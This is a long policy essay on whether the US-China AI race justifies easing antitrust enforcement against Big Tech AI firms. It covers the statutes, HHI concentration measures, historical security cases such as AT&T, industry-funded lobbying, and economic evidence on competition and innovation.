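# Does the race with China justify easing antitrust scrutiny of Big Tech AI firms?

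## US antitrust law and what easing it would mean

US antitrust law protects competition between firms. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it at the federal level, and state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Between 2020 and 2024, the two federal agencies sued Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple over their market power. Those companies, along with Microsoft and Nvidia, now supply much of the money, chips and computing power behind American artificial intelligence (AI).

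Supporters of easing antitrust scrutiny argue that weakening Big Tech AI firms could let Chinese rivals overtake them. This is a version of the older national-champions argument, which holds that a country should protect or tolerate its largest firms so that they can beat foreign rivals. Opponents answer that competition produced the American lead and that depending on a handful of firms is itself a security risk. The AI labs OpenAI and Anthropic also have a stake because they take Big Tech money, compete with Big Tech products and sometimes want to cooperate with each other.

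US antitrust law already allows much of what a firm might do to outpace China, such as building larger data centres, hiring more researchers or training bigger models. The law applies to agreements with rivals, some conduct by dominant firms, and mergers.

### The statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal *per se*, so once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the court won't consider whether it did any good. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The per se rule would apply if two AI labs agreed on a common price for access to their models, but a court would almost certainly use the rule of reason if they agreed to share warnings about cyberattacks. A pacing agreement, in which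 labs promise each other to limit or slow the development of more capable models, is harder to classify. Its purpose may be safety, but a promise among rivals to hold back a better product closely resembles a promise to restrict output, which courts have usually treated as illegal per se.

Section 2 of the same act prohibits monopolization. A plaintiff must show that the firm has monopoly power in a defined market and that it won or kept that power by shutting rivals out rather than simply by offering something better, so a large market share alone is not enough. A dominant maker of AI chips could break section 2 by refusing to supply customers who also bought from a competitor. The best-known pending example is the Google search case, which both sides have appealed, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

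Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" (quoted in Fisher, *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines*). The words "may be" let enforcers act on a prediction. The standard AI example is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, which licenses chip designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. The OECD's *National security considerations in competition enforcement* recounts that the British competition authority feared Nvidia would restrict or degrade their access to those designs. The FTC also challenged the deal, and Nvidia gave it up.

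Section 7 also covers buying part of a company's shares, which is one reason enforcers have looked at AI partnerships. In these partnerships, a Big Tech firm invests heavily in an AI lab without merging with it, usually in a deal tied to cloud computing. An FTC staff report (2025) examined the partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers.

### What counts as harm

Since the late 1970s, most American courts and enforcers have applied some version of the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on prices, output, quality and innovation for buyers. Under this standard, a merger that only makes a big firm bigger is allowed. The neo-Brandeisians, named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, think this is too narrow and that antitrust should also limit concentrated private power as such. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, is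 the most prominent of them, but some Republicans share the instinct. In 2025 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that Trump's own appointees shared it, and quoted the statement "Big is bad" from Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner.

R Street defends both the consumer welfare standard and the China argument, but the two fit together less well than it suggests. In its strict form, the standard leaves no room for geopolitics. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* quotes a 2016 submission in which the US government said that the public interest is best served by looking "exclusively" at competition. On that view, beating a Chinese rival counts only if buyers benefit. Neo-Brandeisians already accept political aims in antitrust, so they have weaker grounds for excluding security. They dispute the claim that giant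 private firms provide it.

### Measuring concentration

Merger review usually starts from a number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. For a market of five firms with shares of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent:

30² + 20² + 20² + 15² + 15² = 900 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 225 = 2,150

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* notes that the two agencies' guidelines class a market above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". The agencies presume that a merger of competitors is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. According to JD Supra's *What You Need to Know*, they also presume a merger is illegal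 if the merged firm would have more than 30 percent of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points.

The rise in the HHI is twice the product of the two merging firms' shares. If the two 15-percent firms merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 15 × 15 = 450, to 2,600, and the presumption would apply. But if a firm with 30 percent bought a start-up with 1 percent, the HHI would rise by only 60 points, too few for either trigger. So the concentration test can miss the purchase of a small AI company that might have become a serious rival, and enforcers need other evidence to stop such a deal.

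The 1,800 threshold is a policy choice. The 2010 guidelines had set it at 2,500, with a rise of more than 200, so the five-firm market described above crossed the threshold without any firm changing size (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The guidelines do not bind judges, and the Congressional Research Service doubted that courts would follow the agencies in giving market structure so much weight on its own. In early 2025, after the change of administration, the new FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the guidelines remained in effect. Reason's *Meet the New FTC* criticized that decision, calling the guidelines a departure from consumer welfare.

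Whether Chinese firms count as part of the market affects this calculation. If one of the 20-percent firms is Chinese, the government bars it on security grounds, and its customers move to the other four in proportion to their size, the HHI rises from 2,150 to about 2,730. Keeping Chinese suppliers out therefore makes an American merger look worse under ordinary antitrust rules. European regulators faced a similar issue in 2019, when the train makers Siemens and Alstom wanted to merge and pointed to large Chinese competitors. The European Commission blocked the deal. According to the OECD, it found those competitors unlikely to become credible bidders for European rail signalling within five years, partly because some railway managers had security worries about buying from them.

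Existing antitrust law already takes account of Chinese competition where Chinese products actually compete in the American market. In the FTC's case against Meta, the court considered the competitive strength of TikTok, an app of Chinese origin, when it assessed Meta's market power, and Meta won.

### Three meanings of "easing"

People who want lighter antitrust for the sake of the AI race can mean quite different things.

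Supporters of easing may want lighter merger review, with higher thresholds, fewer challenges and more deals let through. Their China argument is about scale, but they have to explain why the firms need mergers to reach it. By R Street's own figure, the top Big Tech firms committed $320 billion to AI development in 2025 alone, and firms with budgets like that can get very large without merging. Under the usual legal test, as the OECD describes it, a claimed benefit must be specific to the merger, verifiable and likely to reach consumers. R Street makes a better argument that the prospect of selling to a large firm encourages investors to fund start-ups.

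Or they may want milder remedies against firms that have already lost in court. A structural remedy makes a firm sell or separate part of its business, while a conduct remedy only changes how it behaves. The security concern is more concrete here, because a break-up or a data-sharing order could disrupt systems the military relies on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* deals only with remedies, and does not propose changing the rules on liability or exempting any firm. Foster and Arnold's paper on how breaking up Big Tech might affect the Pentagon leaves open three questions that would need answers: whether smaller firms would innovate more or less, whether the Pentagon could buy from them as easily, and whether they could keep their tools out of adversaries' hands.

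The last possibility is an antitrust exemption, a legal rule that shields specified cooperation between competitors. The race with China is a reason for an exemption that lets labs share information about, say, foreign attempts at distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). But it is also a reason against exempting agreements to slow AI development for safety, which would reduce the American lead unless Chinese labs slowed down as well.

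### Where national security can enter

Neither the Sherman Act nor the Clayton Act contains a general national-security defence, and the rule of reason does not supply one. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued to the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court refused to consider the argument because the rule covers only effects on competition. The OECD similarly treats security as relevant to a competition authority when it changes the facts about competition, and otherwise as a matter for other regimes, such as foreign investment screening.

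In practice, national security has influenced antitrust outcomes in other ways. O'Keefe's study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) collects twelve American examples.

The broadest way to ease antitrust law is for prosecutors to use their discretion not to bring cases. During the Second World War, the War and Navy departments persuaded President Roosevelt to suspend most antitrust enforcement from March 1942 to June 1945. The suspension halted more than twenty cases. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Antitrust Division, tried to prosecute railroads for price-fixing anyway, lost, and resigned. But Roosevelt's order only postponed enforcement, because it also paused the statute of limitations, and the government brought many cases after the war.

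The government can also ease antitrust enforcement by settling cases. In 1952 President Truman ordered a criminal investigation of the large oil companies for running an international cartel. Iran had nationalized its oil the year before, and as that crisis dragged on, the State Department wanted the same companies to help resolve it, so Truman reduced the case to a civil one. Years later, three of the companies settled through consent decrees (negotiated court orders), and the Justice Department dropped the rest of the case in 1968. Truman also used the Defense Production Act, which allows exceptions to antitrust law for national security, to let oil companies coordinate supplies to Europe.

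Antitrust remedies can also serve national security, sometimes through more enforcement. Standard Oil had divided markets with the German chemical company I.G. Farben, which left Germany in control of know-how for making synthetic rubber. When Japan cut off natural rubber in the Pacific, the Justice Department sued. The 1942 settlement cut the companies' ties and let anyone use the patents royalty-free for the rest of the war.

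O'Keefe finds that security concerns have influenced antitrust enforcement many times over the past century, but that the government has rarely used antitrust to pursue unrelated security aims. He found one instance, the suit against the United Fruit Company. Officials delayed the suit while the company was fighting a left-wing government in Guatemala, then revived it after a US-backed coup, when Washington wanted some distance from the company. He also concludes that economics has gained weight over time where it conflicts with security, and he identifies Ronald Reagan's decision to let the break-up of AT&T go ahead over the Pentagon's objections as a turning point. Presidents, he finds, play an important part in settling such conflicts.

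The study covers only twelve cases, and O'Keefe considers its conclusions highly uncertain, since an intervention of this kind may leave no record. The older cases are also an imperfect match for AI. Officials in the 1940s and 1950s could usually point to a particular need, such as munitions or oil for Europe, whereas the goal of staying ahead of China has no comparable end date. Still, the study establishes that a president who wants to ease antitrust for security reasons has never had to wait for Congress.

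### Who decides now

That power grew in June 2026. Since 1935 the president had been able to remove FTC commissioners only for cause, which gave the agency some independence. Unlike the Justice Department, it could in principle press a case that the president disliked. The Supreme Court struck down the for-cause requirement in a 6–3 decision, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, and the president can now remove commissioners at will. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the FTC as now just as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

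Companies have noticed where the discretion lies. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* advises technology firms to frame their business decisions around innovation, workforce growth and US competitiveness. The China argument can thus work as a pitch to enforcers, deal by deal, with no change in the law. It has limits, since a president cannot call off the states or private plaintiffs. Nor has White House control ended the federal cases so far. In December 2026 the main ones outside Google stand as follows:

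- **Meta:** A judge dismissed the FTC's case after trial in 2025, and the agency is asking an appeals court to revive it, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).
- **Amazon:** The FTC and a group of states are due to go to trial on 29 March 2027, the date in the court order that MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) reported, though the two sides have since argued over a postponement.
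- **Apple:** The company made several settlement offers to the Justice Department, whose antitrust chief wants to resolve inherited cases quickly, as Constantin (2026), in *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ*, reported in July; in October the two sides were still fighting over documents.
- **Microsoft:** The FTC was investigating the company in mid-2025, according to R Street, and US technology managers were still calling on regulators to act over its cloud licensing in October 2026, as Woollacott (2026), in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties*, reported, which suggests that no case had followed.

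## The case for leaving large AI firms intact

Several of the federal cases described above are about search, shopping or social networks, so anyone who thinks they endanger American AI has to explain the connection. The explanation is mostly about money. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. The most capable AI models require spending on chips, data centres and research that only a few firms can afford.
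2. Chinese rivals have their government's support, so they can keep spending even where they make no profit.
3. If American enforcers weaken a large American firm, its customers and its lead pass to Chinese firms and not to American start-ups.
4. The US armed forces and intelligence agencies buy from the same large firms, so the damage reaches national security directly.

The cost argument is the easiest to defend. A developer pays to train a model once, before selling anything, and can then serve it to any number of customers. Suppose a firm can spend $10 billion on one training run. If a court split it into two equal firms and both stayed in AI, each would have $5 billion, and they would need another $10 billion between them to train two models on the original scale. Training also keeps getting more expensive. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites research showing that the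 computing power used in training has doubled about every six months. That is much faster than chips get cheaper.

But this is an argument against splitting a firm's AI budget, which few antitrust remedies would do. A firm forced to sell its browser or app store would lose revenue, and perhaps a way of reaching users, but it would keep its researchers and data centres together.

The fullest case for relying on private giants to match Chinese state support comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank founded by Robert Atkinson and funded partly by large technology companies. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* argues that the federal debt leaves Washington unable to afford subsidies on the Chinese scale, so companies will have to pay for the research themselves. By ITIF's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together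 spent more on research and development in 2021 than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined. Many start-ups, on this view, are "sitting ducks" because they lack scale and capital.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks because it covers all of the five companies' research, from phones to online shopping, and is five years old. The lead it shows is also so wide that a remedy costing one of the firms a tenth of its budget would leave most of it in place. ITIF would need to show that nobody else in America would spend the money as effectively.

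Large technology companies worked with the military before the current AI boom. According to a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), harm to national security is one of the most serious and least recognized risks of a break-up, because these companies contribute directly to military and intelligence operations. ITIF (2025) later made the same argument with China as the main rival. But the Pentagon may not need each supplier in its present form. A separated cloud business could keep selling to the Pentagon, though Foster and Arnold left open whether it would do so as easily and securely.

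### Who has made the argument

Mark Zuckerberg went to Congress in April 2018, after a data leak at Facebook, with notes for answering questions about breaking up the company. A photographer captured the notes, and Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quoted them: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." He told the senators that Chinese internet companies were a real strategic and competitive threat, according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*. That July he told the technology site Recode that a break-up would let Chinese firms in, a fear that Firstpost considered reasonable. TikTok later became the kind of competitor he had warned about, but it did so while Facebook was still intact.

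Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, applied the argument to AI. At an event in 2020, when he still had a huge holding in Alphabet, he said the government should make sure American companies dominate globally (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). He also said that no company could replace public money for AI research, which is hard to reconcile with ITIF's hope that company budgets will fund it. In Axios' *Eric Schmidt's China alarm* (2022), he called antitrust "a domestic issue" and said the real issue was beating China. He conceded that the industry had its excesses and wanted laws aimed at specific harms instead of break-ups.

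In September 2021, twelve former security officials, including the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, wrote to House leaders about a package of antitrust bills. They warned that the US could lose its technological edge if it broke up American giants while Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were left alone, as Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) reported. They did not mention that Beijing was cracking down on its own technology companies. Chinese regulators were then trying to break up the payments app Alipay.

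Three of the twelve signed again in April 2022, this time the *Open Letter from Former Defense, Intelligence, Homeland Security, and Cyber Officials* (Clapper, Harman, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). The letter relied mainly on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and on cyberattacks, and did not mention AI. Its most specific complaint was about clauses in the bills that would make large platforms give all business users equal access. Foreign companies could count as business users, so the signatories feared that hostile states would get into American software and hardware. That was a serious objection to the wording of the bills, which Congress could have met by excluding companies from hostile states or adding a security exception, but it is a much weaker reason to enforce antitrust law less.

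Many of the signatories had links to the industry. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Politico found that all twelve from 2021 had financial ties to large technology companies, directly or through organizations that those companies fund. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), an anti-monopoly group, raised those ties in a letter to Congress. In 2022 a footnote disclosed that the law firm of one signatory, Jeh Johnson, had technology clients with an interest in the bills, which later died in Congress. But Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, disclosed nothing when he and two other former officials wrote to Congress that year. Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, found from tax records that a trade group representing Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500.

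Facebook also funded advertising through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that started in late 2019. Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* inferred that Facebook was at first the group's only funder from a tax filing that showed a single $4 million donation. CNBC later reported that the company gave another $34 million, though The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group* notes that an unnamed source identified the donor. Another $47.5 million came from unidentified donors, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. By 2024 the group had turned to AI, and between February and June it spent at least $150,000 on Facebook advertisements, many of which warned that regulation would let China overtake the US.

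The argument could still be right, whoever paid to spread it. But the signatures are weaker evidence for it, because the signers aren't disinterested experts who reached the same view independently.

### Whether AI markets are already competitive

A more technical argument is based on the risk of mistakes. Enforcers can leave a harmful monopoly alone or punish conduct that was good for buyers. Many antitrust economists think wrongful punishment does more lasting damage, because new competitors tend to wear down a monopoly, while a bad precedent can stand for decades. The risk of mistakes is greater in a fast-moving industry, where the market at issue can disappear before the lawsuit ends.

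ITIF's *Antitrust and AI*, which summarizes testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2025, applies this reasoning to AI. The witness pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic as newcomers leading in models and to CoreWeave as a newcomer in cloud computing. The witness also cited planned 2025 investments of $100 billion by Amazon, $75 billion by Google and $60 billion by Meta as proof of a thriving industry. Those budgets suggest that the largest firms see each other as serious competitors, but they also show how much money a newcomer would have to raise.

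Akimitsu offers a way to check the claim, having put each stage of AI production on the same concentration index, the HHI, as of July 2026:

| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators (the main AI chips) | 86% (one firm) | not calculated |
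| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The evidence supports ITIF on models and cloud computing, where concentration is below the agencies' 1,800-point threshold. Further up the supply chain, concentration is extreme. Akimitsu argues that antitrust can do little there because the bottlenecks are in foreign or state hands: TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and China produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips. That is true of most of the bottlenecks, but Nvidia, the dominant maker of accelerators, is American, and its 86 percent share alone adds 7,396 points to the index.

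These bottlenecks also limit the benefits of size. Letting an American cloud company grow by merger doesn't increase the supply of lithography machines, although a bigger customer may be able to help its suppliers expand by paying them in advance.

The two low figures should be read with some caution. The figure for models covers a single day on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models. Its users probably spread their use across more companies than people who use whatever comes with their phone or office software. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent of activity there, against 33 percent for American developers. If buyers had to avoid Chinese models, each American developer's share would roughly triple, and its contribution to the HHI would rise about ninefold. The figure for cloud computing uses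 revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity, as Akimitsu acknowledges.

A bigger problem is that Akimitsu's calculation treats the firms as independent, even though Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Two independent firms with 20 percent each add 800 points to the index. If one controlled the other, they would add 1,600, and a large minority stake with a cloud contract attached should add something in between. Measuring one stage at a time also obscures Google's presence at several stages, since it designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and distributes them through its search engine and phones.

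ITIF's claims about AI are also hard to reconcile. If newcomers lead in models, the giants aren't the only American firms able to compete with China. But if the newcomers needed the giants' money to get there, they are less independent than a count of competitors suggests. A defender could reply that AI partnerships use the profits of old firms to fund new rivals. That is plausible as long as the investor can't decide how hard the lab competes.

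The same data support one part of the China argument, that Chinese models are close substitutes for American ones, at least for developers who choose freely. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, and American organizations released 68. These counts are weak evidence of which models are best. In any case, Chinese developers got this close to their American rivals while every large American firm was intact.

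### RCA, Xerox and AT&T

Past antitrust cases can help show whether weakening an American firm causes it to lose ground to foreign competitors. ITIF's *Antitrust Can Hurt U.S. Competitiveness* summarizes an article in which Atkinson argued that antitrust actions against RCA, AT&T and Xerox helped European and Japanese firms.

RCA was the world's largest consumer electronics firm in the 1950s, when the Justice Department made it license its patents for free. ITIF says Japanese manufacturers benefited. Xerox may be Atkinson's best example. It agreed in 1975 to license its copier patents, and Japanese companies such as Canon and Ricoh went on to take much of the copier market. But the antitrust actions didn't necessarily cause these gains. Japanese firms also gained on American carmakers, though no enforcer had broken up those companies or taken away their patents.

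The evidence on AT&T is better, because economists have estimated what would have happened without the government's intervention. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The Defense Department lobbied against the split. It helped get the case frozen during the Korean War, and the defence secretary later wrote that a split would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The 1956 settlement left the company whole, but barred it from any business outside telecommunications and made it license 7,820 existing patents for free.

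Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technology class that had drawn the same number of citations before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. Then, once the licensing terms were expected, citations to the Bell patents rose 17 percent relative to the others over about five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 percent among large, old companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later called the lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial chip industry. ITIF correctly complains that Siemens and Ericsson also got the transistor technology.

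None of the gain came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020). Rivals could now use Bell's telephone patents but had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. More than half of the patents were mainly useful in other industries, where Bell didn't control the customers. An order to share AI models or data could fail in the same way if the firm sharing them also owned the cloud service or office software through which customers get their AI.

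In 1984 the government separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in technologies where Bell had been active with those in closely related technologies where it had not. After the break-up was announced, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's technologies than expected from the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

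Other companies accounted for the increase. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that matched Bell's earlier record. That shortfall equals about 24 percent of Bell's annual average from 1970 to 1981, but the successors produced more patents of the most-cited kind. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because IBM makes up almost half of the mix, and the government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, which may have changed how much IBM patented.

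These results seem inconsistent with the idea that breaking up a national research champion reduces American innovation. But ITIF also objects to who ended up selling the equipment, which patent counts don't measure. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Foreign inventors also took out more US patents, which Watzinger and Schnitzer exclude from their main estimate because some merely brought existing technology to America. Their data stop in 1990, six years before AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent, which later declined. It seems that American inventors became more productive while American manufacturers lost customers.

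Bell is an imperfect guide to AI. Its regulators tied its profits to its capital, which is probably why free licensing in 1956 did so little harm to its research. Big Tech AI firms have no such protection. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) would extend the lesson of Bell's 1984 breakup to Big Tech only if its companies control something competitors need and those competitors are ready to enter the market once they can get it. Both conditions seem more likely to hold for computing power and access to users than for models, which many companies already supply.

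### The European version

European governments are having a similar debate, though they have far fewer technology giants to protect. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report for the European Commission that European firms need to be larger to compete with American and Chinese ones. He proposed letting merging companies defend a deal by showing that it would help them innovate. The Commission began revising its merger guidelines in May 2025 and planned to adopt new ones in late 2026.

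The main objection is that merger control isn't what keeps European firms small. The Commission blocks fewer than one in a hundred notified deals, and Draghi himself put much of the blame on the barriers that still divide national markets. He also observed that all six American companies then worth more than a trillion euros had started within the previous fifty years, which supports encouraging new firms more than protecting old ones.

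In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products, in 2023. By April 2024 it was warning about more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few American firms. The government then decided that regulators should do more for growth, so in January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. In May it formally told the authority to support growth and investment. Critics object that a regulator will hesitate to confront big investors if ministers can replace its chair over economic policy. Even so, in October 2025 the CMA gave Google and Apple "strategic market status", which lets it impose rules on how they treat customers and rivals.

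## The case that competition serves US security better

Most opponents of easing antitrust accept that the United States is competing with China, but they think protecting the largest firms would make it more likely to lose. Sitaraman (2020) made an early and full version of this case in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, arguing that protected firms innovate less, that large firms with business in China are a security liability, and that a few dominant companies can shape policy to serve their own interests. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

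### Does competition speed up innovation?

In the 1940s the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that a firm pays for research because it hopes for high profits afterwards. If rivals can copy the result at once, the firm loses those profits and its reason to do the research. Large firms also have money to spare. In an essay on antitrust and national security, Laskai and Foster quote Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, making a similar argument that scale allows long-term bets on technologies such as AI.

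Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an outsider does. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million a year, and a new technology would raise that to $100 million. The invention is worth $40 million a year to the monopolist, but $100 million to an outsider who would take over the whole market. If the research costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the outsider will do it.

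The answer changes if the outsider would only get a share of the market. If the two firms would then earn $30 million each, the invention is worth $30 million to the outsider. It is worth $70 million to the monopolist, which keeps earning $100 million instead of $30 million if it gets the invention first, so the monopolist will outbid the outsider. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, credit this argument to Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. A monopolist that fears newcomers may therefore work very hard, but it may also buy them.

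Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by profit margins, with thinner margins indicating stronger competition. Innovation rose with competition, peaked where an industry's margins averaged about 5 percent, and then fell. Because innovation also affects margins, they checked the result using outside shocks to competition, such as the Thatcher government's privatizations, and found the same upside-down U.

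Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are in technology. Where two firms are level and face little competition, both earn good profits and have little reason to pull ahead. Stiffer competition cuts those profits, so they innovate to escape it. Where one firm is already ahead, the laggard has to innovate to catch up, but stiffer competition shrinks its reward for doing so, and it may give up. Because level firms rush to break away, very competitive industries spend more of their time with one firm ahead, and innovation falls overall.

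Taken literally, the curve implies different policies for different parts of the AI industry. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet earn margins several times higher than 5 percent, so more competition should help there. AI labs have been losing money. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan 2025) cites a projected loss of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. That might put models on the other side of the curve, where more competition would hurt, although losses can also come from heavy investment, and British companies before 1995 are a rough guide at best. The leading labs are also close to each other technically, and in theory competition should help most under that condition.

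Later studies have given mixed results. Griffith, who worked on the original study, and Van Reenen conclude in a review that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, but that the effect of competition is more often positive than negative. In hard-disk drives, innovation rose with each additional firm up to three, with no clear gain after that. The evidence from microprocessors is less favorable to opponents of easing. By one model's estimate, Intel would have innovated about 4 percent more without its rival AMD, but higher prices would have left buyers worse off. Someone whose main concern is staying ahead of China might accept those higher prices.

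Size alone doesn't seem to make research more productive. According to Laskai and Foster, larger firms produce fewer innovations per dollar, and a larger share of those innovations are incremental. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asking why his company had a research division at all when OpenAI had built ChatGPT with 250 people. But much of OpenAI's money came from Microsoft, including $1 billion in 2019 that OpenAI took largely because it couldn't otherwise pay for computing power.

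The strongest evidence for the other side comes from competition with China itself. In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) followed American manufacturers as Chinese imports surged between 1991 and 2007. For each percentage point rise in Chinese import penetration in an industry, its companies cut research spending by about 1 percent and took out a little over 1 percent fewer patents. Universities and government bodies did not patent less in the same technologies, so the decline wasn't simply due to a lack of new ideas in those fields. However, a study of twelve European countries found that Chinese competition raised patenting. The inverted U offers one explanation for the difference, since American markets were probably more competitive to begin with.

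One would expect this kind of damage if weakening an American giant handed its customers to Chinese firms. But the losses in Autor and colleagues' data were larger among companies that started out less profitable and with less capital, unlike Alphabet or Nvidia. They also measured competition from Chinese imports, whereas an American start-up that takes customers from Google does its research in America.

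Wu, in *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, argues that antitrust is itself a way to strengthen national industries, by putting pressure on firms where subsidies and tariffs reward them. He compares four American industries. The government repeatedly sued the dominant firms in computing and telecommunications. It prepared a case against General Motors in the 1960s but never filed it, and it let Boeing buy its rival McDonnell Douglas in the 1990s. Computing and telecommunications later produced new leaders and whole new industries, including software and the internet. GM, Ford and Boeing still dominate the car and aircraft industries, which have grown much less. Wu adds that antitrust requires less foresight than subsidy does. A lawsuit could open up AT&T's network even though nobody in the 1970s could have planned to subsidize the internet.

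Four industries are too few to prove much, as Wu more or less admits, and these differ in other ways. Computer chips kept getting much cheaper for decades and aircraft didn't. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, is also a problem for the argument because European governments set it up as a champion and subsidized it. Wu himself counts China's protection of Baidu and Alibaba among the successes of traditional industrial policy. His evidence shows more convincingly that antitrust didn't ruin American computing than that it made the industry great.

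Philippe Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and people on both sides of the antitrust debate have since said his work supports them. Truth on the Market's *What Competition Scholars Should Know About the 2025 Economics Nobel* treats it as a challenge to antitrust policy based on counting firms. The Sling replied that real cases aren't decided by simple counts, and that Aghion himself wants vigorous competition policy. The Sling is right about his views. He told Partridge, in *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, that the technology giants boosted growth at first, but that unrestricted mergers and lax enforcement later kept new companies out.

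### Business in China and dependence on a few suppliers

Sitaraman bases his security argument on Big Tech firms' activities in China. When he wrote, Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple had moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a local partner with close ties to the state. Under Chinese doctrine, companies are expected to share useful technology with the military, so he doubts that such work can stay civilian. Beijing can also threaten the firms' business in China, and that business gives them a reason to lobby Washington on China's behalf, whether or not they think of it that way.

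Some of his examples are dated, and Meta has gone from courting Beijing to attacking it, but the incentive remains. In 2025 Nvidia pressed the US government for permission to sell AI chips to China, against the advice of people who thought the sales would help Chinese developers catch up.

It is less clear that smaller firms would behave better. Sitaraman expects that in a market with many companies, some would stay out of China. He considers the opposite possibility, that a monopolist could afford to give up the Chinese market while small firms on thin margins could not, but rejects it because the largest firms keep trying to enter that market. ITIF's *Open Letter to Speaker Pelosi and Minority Leader McCarthy* (2022) objects that small firms are no more likely than large ones to put national security first. ITIF seems right. Forcing Apple to open its app store, for example, would not move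 its factories out of China. Export controls and investment rules deal with the problem more directly.

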